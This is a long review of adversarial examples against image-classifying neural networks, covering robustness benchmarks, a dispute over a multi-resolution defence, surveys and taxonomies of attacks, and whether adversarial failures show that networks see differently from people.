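On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to where the networks' accuracy is predicted to level off. But they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. By the same calculation, they would score about 96% or 97% on the clean test set, so the attack caused only some of their errors.

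Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, and the rest showed no clear object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

The exact numbers are uncertain because only three people labelled the images, all of them from the research team. The images are also tiny, and the attacks targeted an unusually robust network. Fooling such a network may require changing features that people use too. Still, part of the gap between the best networks and perfect robustness evidently comes from images whose labels no longer fit after the attack.

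### The dispute over multi-resolution networks

The same question came up in an argument over a defence that does not use adversarial training. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a network inspired by the small movements of the human eye. The network receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and makes a separate prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one badly wrong layer cannot decide the answer. The paper reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 figure would still be a record today.

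A group at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind soon reported an adaptive attack that cut the network's accuracy to almost zero. Fort found a mistake in their code, which he documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the code applied the limit of 8/255 to the change in each round instead of to the total change from the clean image, so the total could reach 160/255.

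The attackers acknowledged the error and repeated the work with three more researchers, including Croce and Hein. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, stayed within 8/255 and still cut accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images as they added each part of their PGD attack.

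| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation lowered accuracy by 21.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on CIFAR-100, the largest drops from any of the changes to plain PGD. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CrossMax and the randomness had masked the gradients.

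In his reply, Fort reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network, which uses all 54 layers. He also argued that many successful attacks had changed what the picture looked like for people too, as when a lecture audience took a house for a road. Zhang and colleagues used the public code because the larger models were not available. The two figures are both far below 48%, but they describe different networks, so both can be right.

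Images that no longer show their original class are unlikely to explain the whole fall from 48% to 14%, because they would have to make up about a third of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set invalid in this way. The narrower classes of CIFAR-100 may be easier to change, but Fort gives two examples and doesn't report how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues also found that only some of their perturbations resembled the new class.

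### What a success rate can establish

A failed attack does not prove that an image is safe, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the share of images that keep their assigned label under every permitted perturbation. Invalid images make the measured figure too low, because the network is marked wrong for changing its answer when people would change theirs too.

A lower limit on accuracy under attack requires proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the allowed size changes the correct label. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, certified accuracy is 32.24% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true value lies between them. However, the network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leader's 73.71% has no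 such proof, so a better attack could still lower it.

Even a proof of robustness covers only the stated kind of change. Akhtar and colleagues describe an attack whose changes exceed the certified limit but are still invisible to people, and which makes the defence issue a false certificate for the wrong label. Ordinary changes in a scene can also reverse the ranking of networks. When Croce and colleagues added heavy simulated fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a standard network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

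## Surveys of the attack literature

By 2017 researchers had published so many attacks that newcomers needed a guide. Akhtar and Mian, two computer scientists at the University of Western Australia, published the first broad survey in *IEEE Access* in 2018. It has 195 references and covers attacks on deep networks for computer vision, explanations of why the attacks work, and defences. They wanted to reach people outside computer vision, so they assume only basic knowledge of deep learning. They do not claim the survey is complete.

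### The arrangement of the 2018 survey

The attacks appear mainly in order of date. One exception is the one-pixel attack of 2017, which comes before Carlini and Wagner's attacks of 2016 and DeepFool of 2015, probably because it follows JSMA, which also changes few pixels. This order makes it easy to see how one method led to another, but readers who want to compare methods have only one summary table.

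Akhtar and Mian also separate laboratory attacks from real-world ones, based on how researchers tested the attacks rather than how the attacks work. FGSM and the basic iterative method therefore appear in both parts, first as algorithms and then in the experiment with printed photographs. The laboratory part starts with classifiers and moves on to other tasks, such as segmentation. One perturbation described in that part removes the pedestrians from a network's labelled map of a road scene and leaves most of the map unchanged.

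The real-world part is a reply to researchers who had dismissed adversarial images as a curiosity. It covers both physical objects, such as altered road signs and the 3D-printed turtle, and online services, such as classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. In their 2021 sequel, Akhtar and colleagues define a physical attack as one without access to the digital input, and a real-world attack as any attack on a working system, whether digital or physical.

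### The table of twelve methods

The summary table describes twelve methods, including four not yet covered in this report. UPSET trains a network to produce one perturbation for each target class, meant to work on any image from another class. ANGRI, by the same researchers, produces a separate perturbation for each image. Houdini is for tasks whose usual performance measure, such as word error rate in speech recognition, has no usable gradient. Adversarial transformation networks (ATNs) turn a clean image directly into an adversarial one.

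| Method | Access | Aim | Works on | Norm | Steps | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | White-box | Targeted | One image | ℓ∞ | One | *** |
| FGSM | White-box | Targeted | One image | ℓ∞ | One | *** |
| Basic iterative and least-likely-class | White-box | Untargeted | One image | ℓ∞ | Many | **** |
| JSMA | White-box | Targeted | One image | ℓ0 | Many | *** |
| One-pixel | Black-box | Untargeted | One image | ℓ0 | Many | ** |
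| Carlini and Wagner | White-box | Targeted | One image | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Many | ***** |
| DeepFool | White-box | Untargeted | One image | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Many | **** |
| Universal perturbations | White-box | Untargeted | Most images | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Many | ***** |
| UPSET | Black-box | Targeted | Most images | ℓ∞ | Many | **** |
| ANGRI | Black-box | Targeted | One image | ℓ∞ | Many | **** |
| Houdini | Black-box | Targeted | One image | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Many | **** |
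| ATNs | White-box | Targeted | One image | ℓ∞ | Many | **** |

Each of the first three rows contradicts the survey's own text:

- L-BFGS has the norm ℓ∞ in the table, but the formula in the text minimises the ℓ2 length. The table also gives it one step. Akhtar and Mian define a one-step method as one that does its computation once, for example by taking a single gradient, whereas L-BFGS is an iterative solver.
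- FGSM is "targeted" in the table. In the text, its formula uses the image's correct label and moves away from it, which makes it untargeted. The text describes the version with a target class as a later variation.
- The basic iterative method and the least-likely-class method share one row, marked "untargeted". That is right for the basic method. The other aims at one particular wrong class, so it is targeted by the survey's definition.

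The entry for Houdini is also doubtful. The only black-box test of it that the survey describes is an attack on the speech recogniser Google Voice, using examples transferred from another model.

The asterisks for strength are the least reliable part of the table. According to the caption, they reflect the "impression from the reviewed literature", and Akhtar and Mian do not define strength. It can't mean success rate alone, because universal perturbations have five asterisks and the least-likely-class method has only four, although the second caused errors on a larger share of ImageNet pictures. It can't mean the size of the perturbation either, because L-BFGS and FGSM both have three asterisks, although L-BFGS finds much smaller perturbations. A single scale cannot express both the advantage of a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes only once, and that of Carlini and Wagner's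 attacks, which defeated defensive distillation.

### Seven observations, eight years later

Akhtar and Mian end with seven general observations:

1. The threat is real.
2. Deep networks in general are vulnerable, whatever their type or task.
3. Adversarial images often transfer well, especially between similar networks.
4. The reasons for the vulnerability need more investigation.
5. Linearity promotes vulnerability.
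6. Attackers can find ways around defences.
7. Research in the area is highly active.

The observation about defences has held up well. Later in 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more. The vulnerability has also proved general, since attacks now work on vision transformers, object detectors and image-captioning models. In 2021 Akhtar and colleagues found that no single theory of its causes explained all the observations, and in 2025 Gorton and Lewis reported that researchers still disagreed.

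The claim about transfer needs the most qualification. As a rough guide to reported rates, Akhtar and colleagues later wrote that perturbations made on the network Inception-v3 reduce the accuracy of its close relative Inception-v4 by about 50%, but reduce the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by only about 25%. Transfer to a chosen label is much rarer than transfer to any wrong label, and the 2018 observation does not distinguish between the two.

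Akhtar and Mian argue that several independent studies support linearity as a cause of adversarial vulnerability, though they accept that it is not the only cause. One of those studies, by Nayebi and Ganguli, reported that networks with strongly non-linear units resisted attack. But Akhtar and Mian also mention a rebuttal by Brendel and Bethge, who found that the attacks had failed because of limited numerical precision and succeeded once the calculation was stable. This makes the evidence for linearity weaker than Akhtar and Mian suggest.

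The survey's examples show that attacks can succeed outside the laboratory, but not that criminals use them or that they would serve a criminal as well as an easier method. In 2021 Akhtar and colleagues still found no convincing argument against the danger from physical attacks, but noted that research on them was less active and that the altered objects tended to be conspicuous. They explained that a camera records only visible light, so people can also see any pattern that reaches the network through a camera.

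Akhtar and Mian hoped that this research would make deep learning robust enough for uses where safety and security are critical. The field has stayed active, but that has not happened. The survey gives a robust accuracy of 45% for Mądry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10, and even the network that now leads RobustBench misclassifies more than a quarter of these small images under attack.

### What the 2018 survey leaves out

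Akhtar and Mian never describe fooling images as an attack. They cite Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's paper once, in a passage on defences, as the source of some images that a detector caught. They also cite a defence by Kardan and Stanley with "fooling" in its title, but describe it only as protection against adversarial attacks. The omission follows from their definition of an adversarial image, which requires a clean original.

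The survey also omits Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper on evasion, although it covers the closely related subject of attacks on malware classifiers. It credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering the weakness. Carlini's (2018) reading list for newcomers to the field puts Biggio's paper first.

### The sequel of 2021

Akhtar and Mian wrote the sequel with Navid Kardan and Mubarak Shah of the University of Central Florida. They divide the attacks into two generations. The first consists of the influential methods from before 2018, which established the basic algorithms and were tested on image classification. The second refines these algorithms and applies them more often to other tasks, such as tracking objects in video.

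Akhtar and colleagues could no longer try to cover everything, because over 3,000 papers had appeared since the first survey. They concentrated on peer-reviewed work from leading venues "to ensure authenticity", and found more than 400 papers in the top six venues over three years. This makes the survey manageable, but peer review at a leading venue doesn't guarantee that a paper's tests are sound. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had each appeared at one of three leading machine learning conferences.

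The picture of the field also depends on the venue. About 74% of papers from machine learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% of those from computer vision venues. Someone who read only the computer vision papers would think the field was mainly about new attacks.

The sequel estimates that more than 95% of the attack literature concerns perturbations for single images rather than universal ones. It also estimates that, among attacks that query the model, those that need only labels outnumber those that need scores by about five to one. Researchers considered 20,000 to 100,000 or more queries per image reasonable for ImageNet-sized images, while about 1,000 were enough for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

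Akhtar and colleagues also object to the common practice of making adversarial images on one ImageNet network, trying them on another, and calling this a black-box attack. Both networks learned from the same photographs and use the same 1,000 labels, so the attacker knows the target's training data. In a strict test, the attacker would never have seen the target's training data or known how many labels it uses. Published transfer rates may therefore overstate how well a real attack would work and how much two independently trained systems have in common.

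The text of the sequel corrects two of the errors in the 2018 table by giving L-BFGS an ℓ2 objective and treating the least-likely-class method as targeted. However, it adds an error by tracing the idea of targeted attacks to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. Szegedy and colleagues had already run targeted attacks in 2013, when they altered images so that AlexNet classified them all as ostriches.

The categories in the sequel overlap because they sort attacks by different criteria. "Gradient-based" refers to how an attack works, "black-box" to what the attacker knows, "unrestricted" to what the attacker may change, and "adaptive" to which defence the attacker wants to beat. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all white-box and transfer attacks would fit under "gradient-based". They also suggest that deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos of people, could count as unrestricted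 attacks. But deepfakes are meant to deceive people, and their own definition requires that people still see the correct meaning and only the model is wrong.

### Other ways to order the field

Researchers with a background in computer security begin by describing the attacker. Biggio and Roli's history classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and separates evasion, which changes the input to a trained model, from poisoning, which tampers with the training data. The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy develops this approach. It first separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, then classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

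In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) also order attacks by stage, from data collection through training and evaluation to deployment. They call it a widespread misconception that the field began in 2014, and cite older work, including fake fingerprints made to fool fingerprint readers. They list Biggio and Roli's history among the works that accept the 2014 date, although that history begins in 2004. They concede that their scheme still reflects the most researched areas, image classification and language.

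Surveys of computer vision focus more on the image and the algorithm. Guo and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, the mechanism, the objective and the domain. The domain can be the pixels of an image file, a physical object, or a model's latent space. Latent-space attacks include those that change a network's internal description of a picture rather than its pixels directly.

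Narrower surveys can use finer distinctions. Wang and colleagues sort transfer attacks into six classes according to what the attacker changes:

- how the attack computes or accumulates gradients
- how it transforms the image before each gradient computation
- what loss it tries to raise
- how signals pass forwards or backwards through the substitute model
- how many substitute models it uses
- whether it trains a generator to produce the images

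Some applications also need their own categories of attack. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) covers systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. It distinguishes obfuscation, in which the attacker avoids being recognised, from impersonation, in which the attacker passes for somebody else. The usual division into targeted and untargeted attacks is of little use here because the system can only answer "same" or "different", which leaves one possible wrong answer for any pair of photographs.

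Kilany and Mahfouz also use the term "semi-white-box" for an attacker who needs full access to the model while training a generator, but none afterwards. ATNs work similarly, but Akhtar and Mian list them as white-box. Kilany and Mahfouz's newer survey still shows the influence of Akhtar and Mian's. Its definition of an adversarial image, an original deliberately altered "through the introduction of perturbations such as noise", nearly paraphrases the older survey's.

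### One attack under three schemes

The one-pixel attack shows how much the choice of scheme matters.

| Scheme | Place of the one-pixel attack |
|---|---|
| Akhtar and Mian | Black-box, untargeted, for one image, ℓ0, many steps, two asterisks |
| Guo and colleagues | Black-box, optimisation-based, targeted or untargeted, in pixel space |
| NIST taxonomy | Predictive system, deployment stage, evasion, by an attacker who can query the model |

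Akhtar and Mian's table shows the most unusual feature of Su and colleagues' attack, the ℓ0 limit, which allows a very large change to a very small part of the picture. They describe the attack as "untargeted", which is incomplete because Su and colleagues also tried to produce chosen labels.

Guo and colleagues divide attack mechanisms into generative models and "gradient-based (optimization-based)" methods, which they describe as using the network's gradient. This leaves no clear place for the one-pixel attack, which uses differential evolution to optimise a single image without a gradient. Square Attack and the evolutionary search that produced fooling images also optimise without a gradient.

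The NIST taxonomy makes clear the practical conditions of these attacks, in which the model is already in use and its owner could notice or limit the queries. But the taxonomy includes very little information about the image. It puts Square Attack in the same category as the one-pixel attack, although Square Attack alters the whole image. The turtle is also an evasion attack on a deployed predictive system, so it differs from them only in what the attacker knows and controls. This is reasonable for a security officer, who has to decide what to protect and when, but less helpful to someone who studies vision, for whom a coloured turtle and a photograph with one odd pixel are very different stimuli.

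None of the three schemes records whether people still see the original object in the altered image, or whether anyone has tested this. Two attacks can therefore have the same entries in all three schemes even if one makes no visible change and the other makes a picture of a house look like a road.

### How many papers there are

The best counts come from Nicholas Carlini's list of all papers on adversarial examples. In November 2019, Carlini put its length at more than 1,000. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by the research group at Waseda University in Tokyo that now continues the list. By September 1, 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month, bringing the total to about 16,500.

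The total is approximate because its two parts were compiled by different methods. The Waseda group trained a program on Carlini's list to recognise similar papers, and includes any paper the program scores at 40% or higher. In a test on papers it had not seen, the program almost always ranked a paper that belonged on the list above one that did not, but the low threshold still lets in some doubtful cases, such as an August 2026 paper about detecting attacks on web databases.

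The count also includes papers that aren't about images. The 226 entries for that month include work on language models, robots, speech and network traffic. Nobody appears to have counted the papers on image classifiers separately, so 16,500 better describes the size of the wider field.

### What a survey can establish

A survey is good evidence of how varied attacks are. If Akhtar and Mian describe a working attack that changes one pixel and another that changes every pixel, then both kinds exist, even if the summary table contains errors. A survey can also reveal assumptions that researchers share. The caption of the 2018 table describes the norms as limits that make perturbations imperceptible, and it applies this description to all twelve methods, including two that may change a pixel completely. This is evidence that researchers commonly equated a small norm with an invisible change.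 Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice the change.

Figures in surveys need more care because later work may have revised them. For example, Akhtar and Mian give a success rate for the one-pixel attack that Su and colleagues later lowered.

A survey can follow a formal procedure for selecting papers and still not describe the selection well enough for anyone to reproduce it. Morshed and colleagues used PRISMA, a standard protocol for systematic reviews, to find 32 studies of the one-pixel attack. They report starting with 3,929 records from three databases and removing 3,647 duplicates, which left 282. But one of the databases, Scopus, supplied 657 records, so removing duplicates should have left at least 657 unless Scopus listed many papers more than once. The filter probably removed other records as well. They also report retrieving the full text of all 73 papers that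 passed the first screening, but then say that 25 were unavailable. The 32 studies may still be a fair selection.

The relative strength of attacks is the hardest thing to establish from published papers alone, because the papers used different networks, images and limits, so their success rates are not comparable. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the attacks themselves. The momentum attack of 2017 succeeded on an average of 38.3% of images across 13 networks and defences. Two later methods that also modify the gradient step, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, averaged 36.3% and 32.3%. A survey that relied on the claims in the original papers would probably have ranked the newer methods higher. The ranking by Wang and colleagues holds only for the conditions of their benchmark.

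### The 2018 survey as evidence of variety

Akhtar and Mian is an obvious survey for vision scientists to cite when they want to show that adversarial images are varied. Whether it supports that claim depends on whether they mean that the methods vary or that the images themselves do.

The twelve methods in the table differ mostly in what information the attack uses, how many steps it takes, and whether it aims at a particular label. Their results would look far less varied to a person. Nine methods spread small changes over a whole photograph, JSMA and the one-pixel attack change a few pixels strongly, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks come in both forms. All twelve start from an existing input and limit the change by a norm.

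The survey covers the more varied images elsewhere. Photographic negatives and geometric distortions get a sentence or two each in a paragraph on miscellaneous attacks, and the painted turtle and the altered road signs are in the part on real-world attacks. The survey is therefore a sound reference for the claim that networks fail on many kinds of altered picture, but the claim that they classify static or abstract patterns as objects needs a citation to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's experiments.

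## The argument from adversarial failure to a difference in vision

Many vision scientists use DCNNs as models of the primate visual system, which is why they care about adversarial images. Primates recognise objects through the ventral stream, a series of connected brain areas that includes the inferotemporal cortex. DCNNs are loosely based on this biology. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, explains that some of their operations imitate "simple cells" in the mammalian visual cortex and others imitate "complex cells", which seem to help detect a feature wherever it appears.

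The resemblance in design would be weak evidence on its own. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) lists three findings behind the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human object recognition. The networks classify photographs more accurately than any other model, and they best predict which objects people will get wrong and how the brain will respond to a picture. With a good model, researchers could damage parts of the network to study brain injury, one of the uses that Firestone (2020) describes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

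### The argument and its hidden step

Adversarial images seem to count against all this. The argument has three premises:

1. Classifiers confidently mislabel adversarial images.
2. People do not make the same mistakes.
3. Two systems that recognise objects in the same way would fail on the same images.

It follows that classifiers and people recognise objects in different ways. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, introduce the problem in much this form, and Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, reaches the same conclusion. The conclusion depends on the premise about shared failures, which often goes unstated.

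Few people dispute that classifiers mislabel these images. Buckner notes, however, that most adversarial images are artificial, so there is usually no fact about what they "really" show. This objection matters most for fooling images, which have no correct label, and much less for a photograph of a banana with a faint perturbation.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

Networks and people have faced different tests. An attacker can use a network's gradients to fool it, but a person provides no gradients, as Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* People have therefore been tested only on transferred images, which were made to fool networks.

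A network can also look safe under those conditions. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the transformer ViT resisted most of the images that a basic attack made for ResNet-50, but almost none of the images that another attack made for ViT itself. Similarly, people might resist images made for networks but still be vulnerable to images made for people.

Some researchers reply that visual illusions are adversarial images for people. Borji objects that an illusion takes skill and effort to create, whereas a single gradient step can fool a network. But this difference arises partly because the inventor of an illusion has no gradient to follow. Wichmann and Geirhos object more convincingly that an attacker can start with almost any photograph, whereas an illusion needs a particular figure, such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations.

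For the same reason, Wichmann and Geirhos do not count ambiguous or merely difficult pictures as adversarial. They apply the usual mathematical definition to people, so an image is adversarial if an observer labels the original correctly but chooses another class after a perturbation no larger than ε. They write that nobody knows of an adversarial image for humans by this definition.

Wichmann and Geirhos use a photograph of bananas as their example. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 brightness steps, PGD made a ResNet-50 label it a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. They believe that no perturbation this small could make a person see a crocodile, and call this the "crocodile conjecture". They would consider it refuted if people forced to choose between "banana" and "crocodile" chose "crocodile" after looking directly at the picture for at least 100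 to 200 milliseconds.

Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with hurried viewers does not meet this standard. They showed photographs for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, used pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and made the pictures large enough to extend into peripheral vision, which is less sharp. Even without perturbations, participants chose the right one of the two classes only about 75% of the time. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the perturbations, which were larger than 0.01, were meaningful to people, but do not think this shows that people share the networks' weakness.

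They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether adversarial images for humans exist. They are still confident because people rely heavily on shape, which a tiny perturbation can hardly alter. This is a good reason to doubt that such a perturbation could make people mistake a banana for a crocodile, but a weaker one for classes with nearly the same shape, such as two breeds of dog.

Some networks now resist perturbations of this size too. The leading ImageNet network on RobustBench still labels most images correctly under a limit that allows larger changes than the one in the banana example. Resistance to tiny changes therefore separates people from ordinary networks much more clearly than from the most robust ones.

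### Whether similar systems fail on the same images

Dujmović and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to the premise about shared failures. They cite Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey for the many methods of making adversarial images, and add that some of these images do not transfer even between DCNNs. Nobody concludes from this that the networks differ fundamentally, since current DCNNs are very similar by design. By the same reasoning, an image that fools DCNNs but not people does not by itself show a fundamental difference between them.

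The survey supports only the first half of this objection, because Akhtar and Mian also observe that adversarial images often transfer well between similar networks. The evidence for poor transfer comes from experiments such as one by Szegedy and colleagues, in which few adversarial images transferred between two networks trained on different halves of MNIST.

If an adversarial image made for one DCNN fails to fool people, the strength of this evidence for a difference in vision depends on the transfer rate, which is how often such images also fool other DCNNs. Suppose human vision either resembles a DCNN as closely as another DCNN does, or works differently. If it works differently, the image will almost certainly fail to fool a person, so the probability of failure is about 1. If it resembles a DCNN, the probability of failure is 1 minus the transfer rate. The first probability divided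 by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the failure favours a difference. The table uses invented transfer rates, and its last column assumes the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with.

| Transfer rate between similar networks | Probability of failure if vision resembles a DCNN | Probability of failure if vision works differently | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a difference after the failure |
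|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | About 1 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 50% | 0.5 | About 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 95% | 0.05 | About 1 | 20 | 95% |

If an adversarial image with a 20% transfer rate between DCNNs fails to fool people, the failure is weak evidence of a difference in vision, because the image would probably have failed to fool another DCNN too. The evidence is strong if the transfer rate is 95%. Experimenters testing for a difference should therefore show people the images that transfer best between networks.

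Even strong evidence of this kind counts only against the claim that DCNNs resemble human vision very closely. Two DCNNs have usually learned from the same photographs and labels, which no person has. Someone who claims only that DCNNs and people share some stages of processing would therefore expect adversarial examples to transfer less often to people than between networks, so a failure to transfer to people would count less against that claim.

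Using more images would strengthen the evidence if their chances of transferring were independent. If ten images each had a 20% chance of transferring to a similar system, all ten would fail to transfer only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.25 for one image to about 9 for ten.

But images from one method are not independent tests. Suppose the method's images transfer 40% of the time for half of all pairs of similar networks, and never for the other half. The average is still 20%, but the chance that all ten images fail is just over 50%. The likelihood ratio is only about 2, and a thousand more images from the same method would hardly raise it. Real attacks can be just as uneven. For example, one made on ViT transferred well to VGG-16 but poorly to three other transformers.

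Using several unrelated methods helps more than adding images. Buckner recommends a similar strategy, triangulation, for deciding which of the patterns that networks detect are real. Sociologists triangulate when they have no fully reliable method, by asking the same question in as many different ways as possible and putting more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Buckner warns that researchers need to know what causes a pattern before they can tell which methods are independent.

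### How variety helps the argument, and how it can mislead

Unrelated methods can also rule out explanations that have little to do with how people recognise objects. One is acuity, the fineness of detail that the eye can resolve. A network receives the exact pixel values, but a person sees them on a screen and through an eye that blurs them further. Firestone points out that some perturbations are too small to change even one bit on an ordinary display, so they never reach the viewer. In that case, we can't infer from the person's correct answer how the brain would process the perturbation.

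Dujmović and colleagues doubt that acuity is the main explanation. The same algorithm produced fooling images on which people tended to agree with the network and others on which they did not, and there is no reason to think that only the second group relied on invisible detail. Other attacks change something obvious, such as an object's colour or pose. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts, for example, can turn a dog blue. Dujmović and colleagues argue that networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

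The human side of this comparison needs more testing. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study in which slightly unusual viewpoints cut accuracy from 70–80% to below 20% in most of the eight networks tested. They say people recognise the objects effortlessly, but they are judging by the examples printed in the paper. Ollikka did test people and found a similar result when they had time to look. Colour and pose attacks fall outside the strict definition that Wichmann and Geirhos use for humans, because they change many pixels by large amounts. These attacks can be evidence of a difference in vision, but not that people are immune to tiny perturbations.

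The variety of adversarial images has a drawback too, because it lets experimenters choose images that favour either answer. Dujmović and colleagues moved people's agreement with the network from well above chance to below it by swapping one fooling image for another of the same class. Firestone suggests that people may be more sensitive to attacks that have to fool many systems under many conditions, in which case an experimenter who used only these attacks would find more similarity between people and networks.

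Wichmann and Geirhos's thought experiment depends on selecting particular images. They imagine one set of adversarial images and slightly unusual viewpoints on which networks score 0% and people do well, and a second set of distorted images on which people do badly and networks do very well. They argue that this would be impossible if people and networks recognised images similarly. But someone could do almost the same with Szegedy and colleagues' two MNIST networks, by collecting the images that fooled only the first network and those that fooled only the second.

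A comparison on images that nobody selected to fool a particular system avoids this problem. Wichmann and Geirhos cite a 2021 study that tested 52 networks and 90 people on altered pictures, such as blurred ones, with more than 85,000 human trials. The networks trained on the most images were about as accurate as people. But even for the best networks, a measure of how much their errors fell on the same pictures as people's was only about half as high as it was between two people. This is better evidence of a difference than the thought experiment, though it shows only a partial mismatch.

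The choice of images can also create an apparent difference between people and networks. Firestone describes a study in which people recognised an airplane from a small patch of a photograph but failed abruptly when the patch became slightly smaller. Networks got worse only gradually, and the researchers concluded that human recognition was fundamentally different. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When another group chose patches by testing networks instead, the networks also failed abruptly.

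### Performance and competence

Firestone argues that a system's performance, meaning what it does when tested, can be a poor guide to its competence, meaning what it knows. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall but have poor control of their hands.

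The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their inability to speak.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines similarly fair:

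- Give the machine human limits. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of their networks, and the perturbations that still fooled them sometimes added features that looked doglike to people as well.
- Give people the machine's limits. A network can answer only with labels from its list, so it may say "crossword puzzle" when a person would say "a pattern that looks a bit like a crossword puzzle".
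- Adapt the task to each, as in the study where the networks determined their own patches.

These adjustments explain some adversarial failures better than others. The limited list of labels makes a network's answers to fooling images less strange, but it can't explain why a network calls a banana a crocodile when "banana" is on the list. The limits of human visual acuity may explain why people miss a faint perturbation, but not why a network fails on a blue dog.

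Firestone accepts that some differences between people and networks remain in a fair test, such as in judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine DCNNs performed at or near chance on such problems. On one problem, the best network was no better than chance after a million training examples, while people needed six. Acuity could not explain this, and people and networks chose between the same two answers.

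Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that visual reasoning may not need feedback connections, contrary to earlier suggestions. Bowers and colleagues count this study among recent reports of networks that can judge whether shapes are the same, but object that the test images closely resembled the training images. In a stricter test with different kinds of shapes, networks failed on most of the new sets.

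### Patterns that the network itself creates

Buckner questions what adversarial failures reveal about a network. Ilyas and colleagues found that perturbations contain information that helps to classify clean images. Buckner suggests that some of the fragile features carrying this information may be artifacts rather than real properties of objects. An artifact is a pattern that a method of processing introduces, and it can still be useful for prediction.

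A lens flare in a photograph is an artifact in this sense. A viewer can use it to locate the sun, but its shape and colour depend partly on the lens, and nothing in the scene looks like it. The Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics is another example. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from one value to another, but the sum overshoots near the jump. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives a wrong value for the signal there. Neither artifact misleads an expert who knows how it arises.

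If some adversarial failures have a similar cause, a network could process most of a picture much as people do and still go wrong where its own processing adds a misleading pattern. The failure would be evidence of a local difference from human vision, not of a wholly different way of seeing. That difference would still matter, because a model of vision should ideally reproduce the artifacts of human vision instead of having its own.

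Buckner does not claim to know which features are artifacts. Some may be real features that people can't perceive. Birds with an extra type of colour receptor, for example, can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Researchers could start by finding out which design choices in a network produce which patterns.

### The wider case against DCNNs as models of vision

Bowers and colleagues discuss about a dozen kinds of discrepancy, of which adversarial images are only one, and their case does not rest on those images. Their main complaint is that most studies favouring the networks measure how well the networks predict people's answers or brain activity over a large set of pictures, without testing which features produce the match. For example, pictures of faces have similar shapes, colours and textures, so a network that relied on texture could predict the responses of a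 brain that relied on shape.

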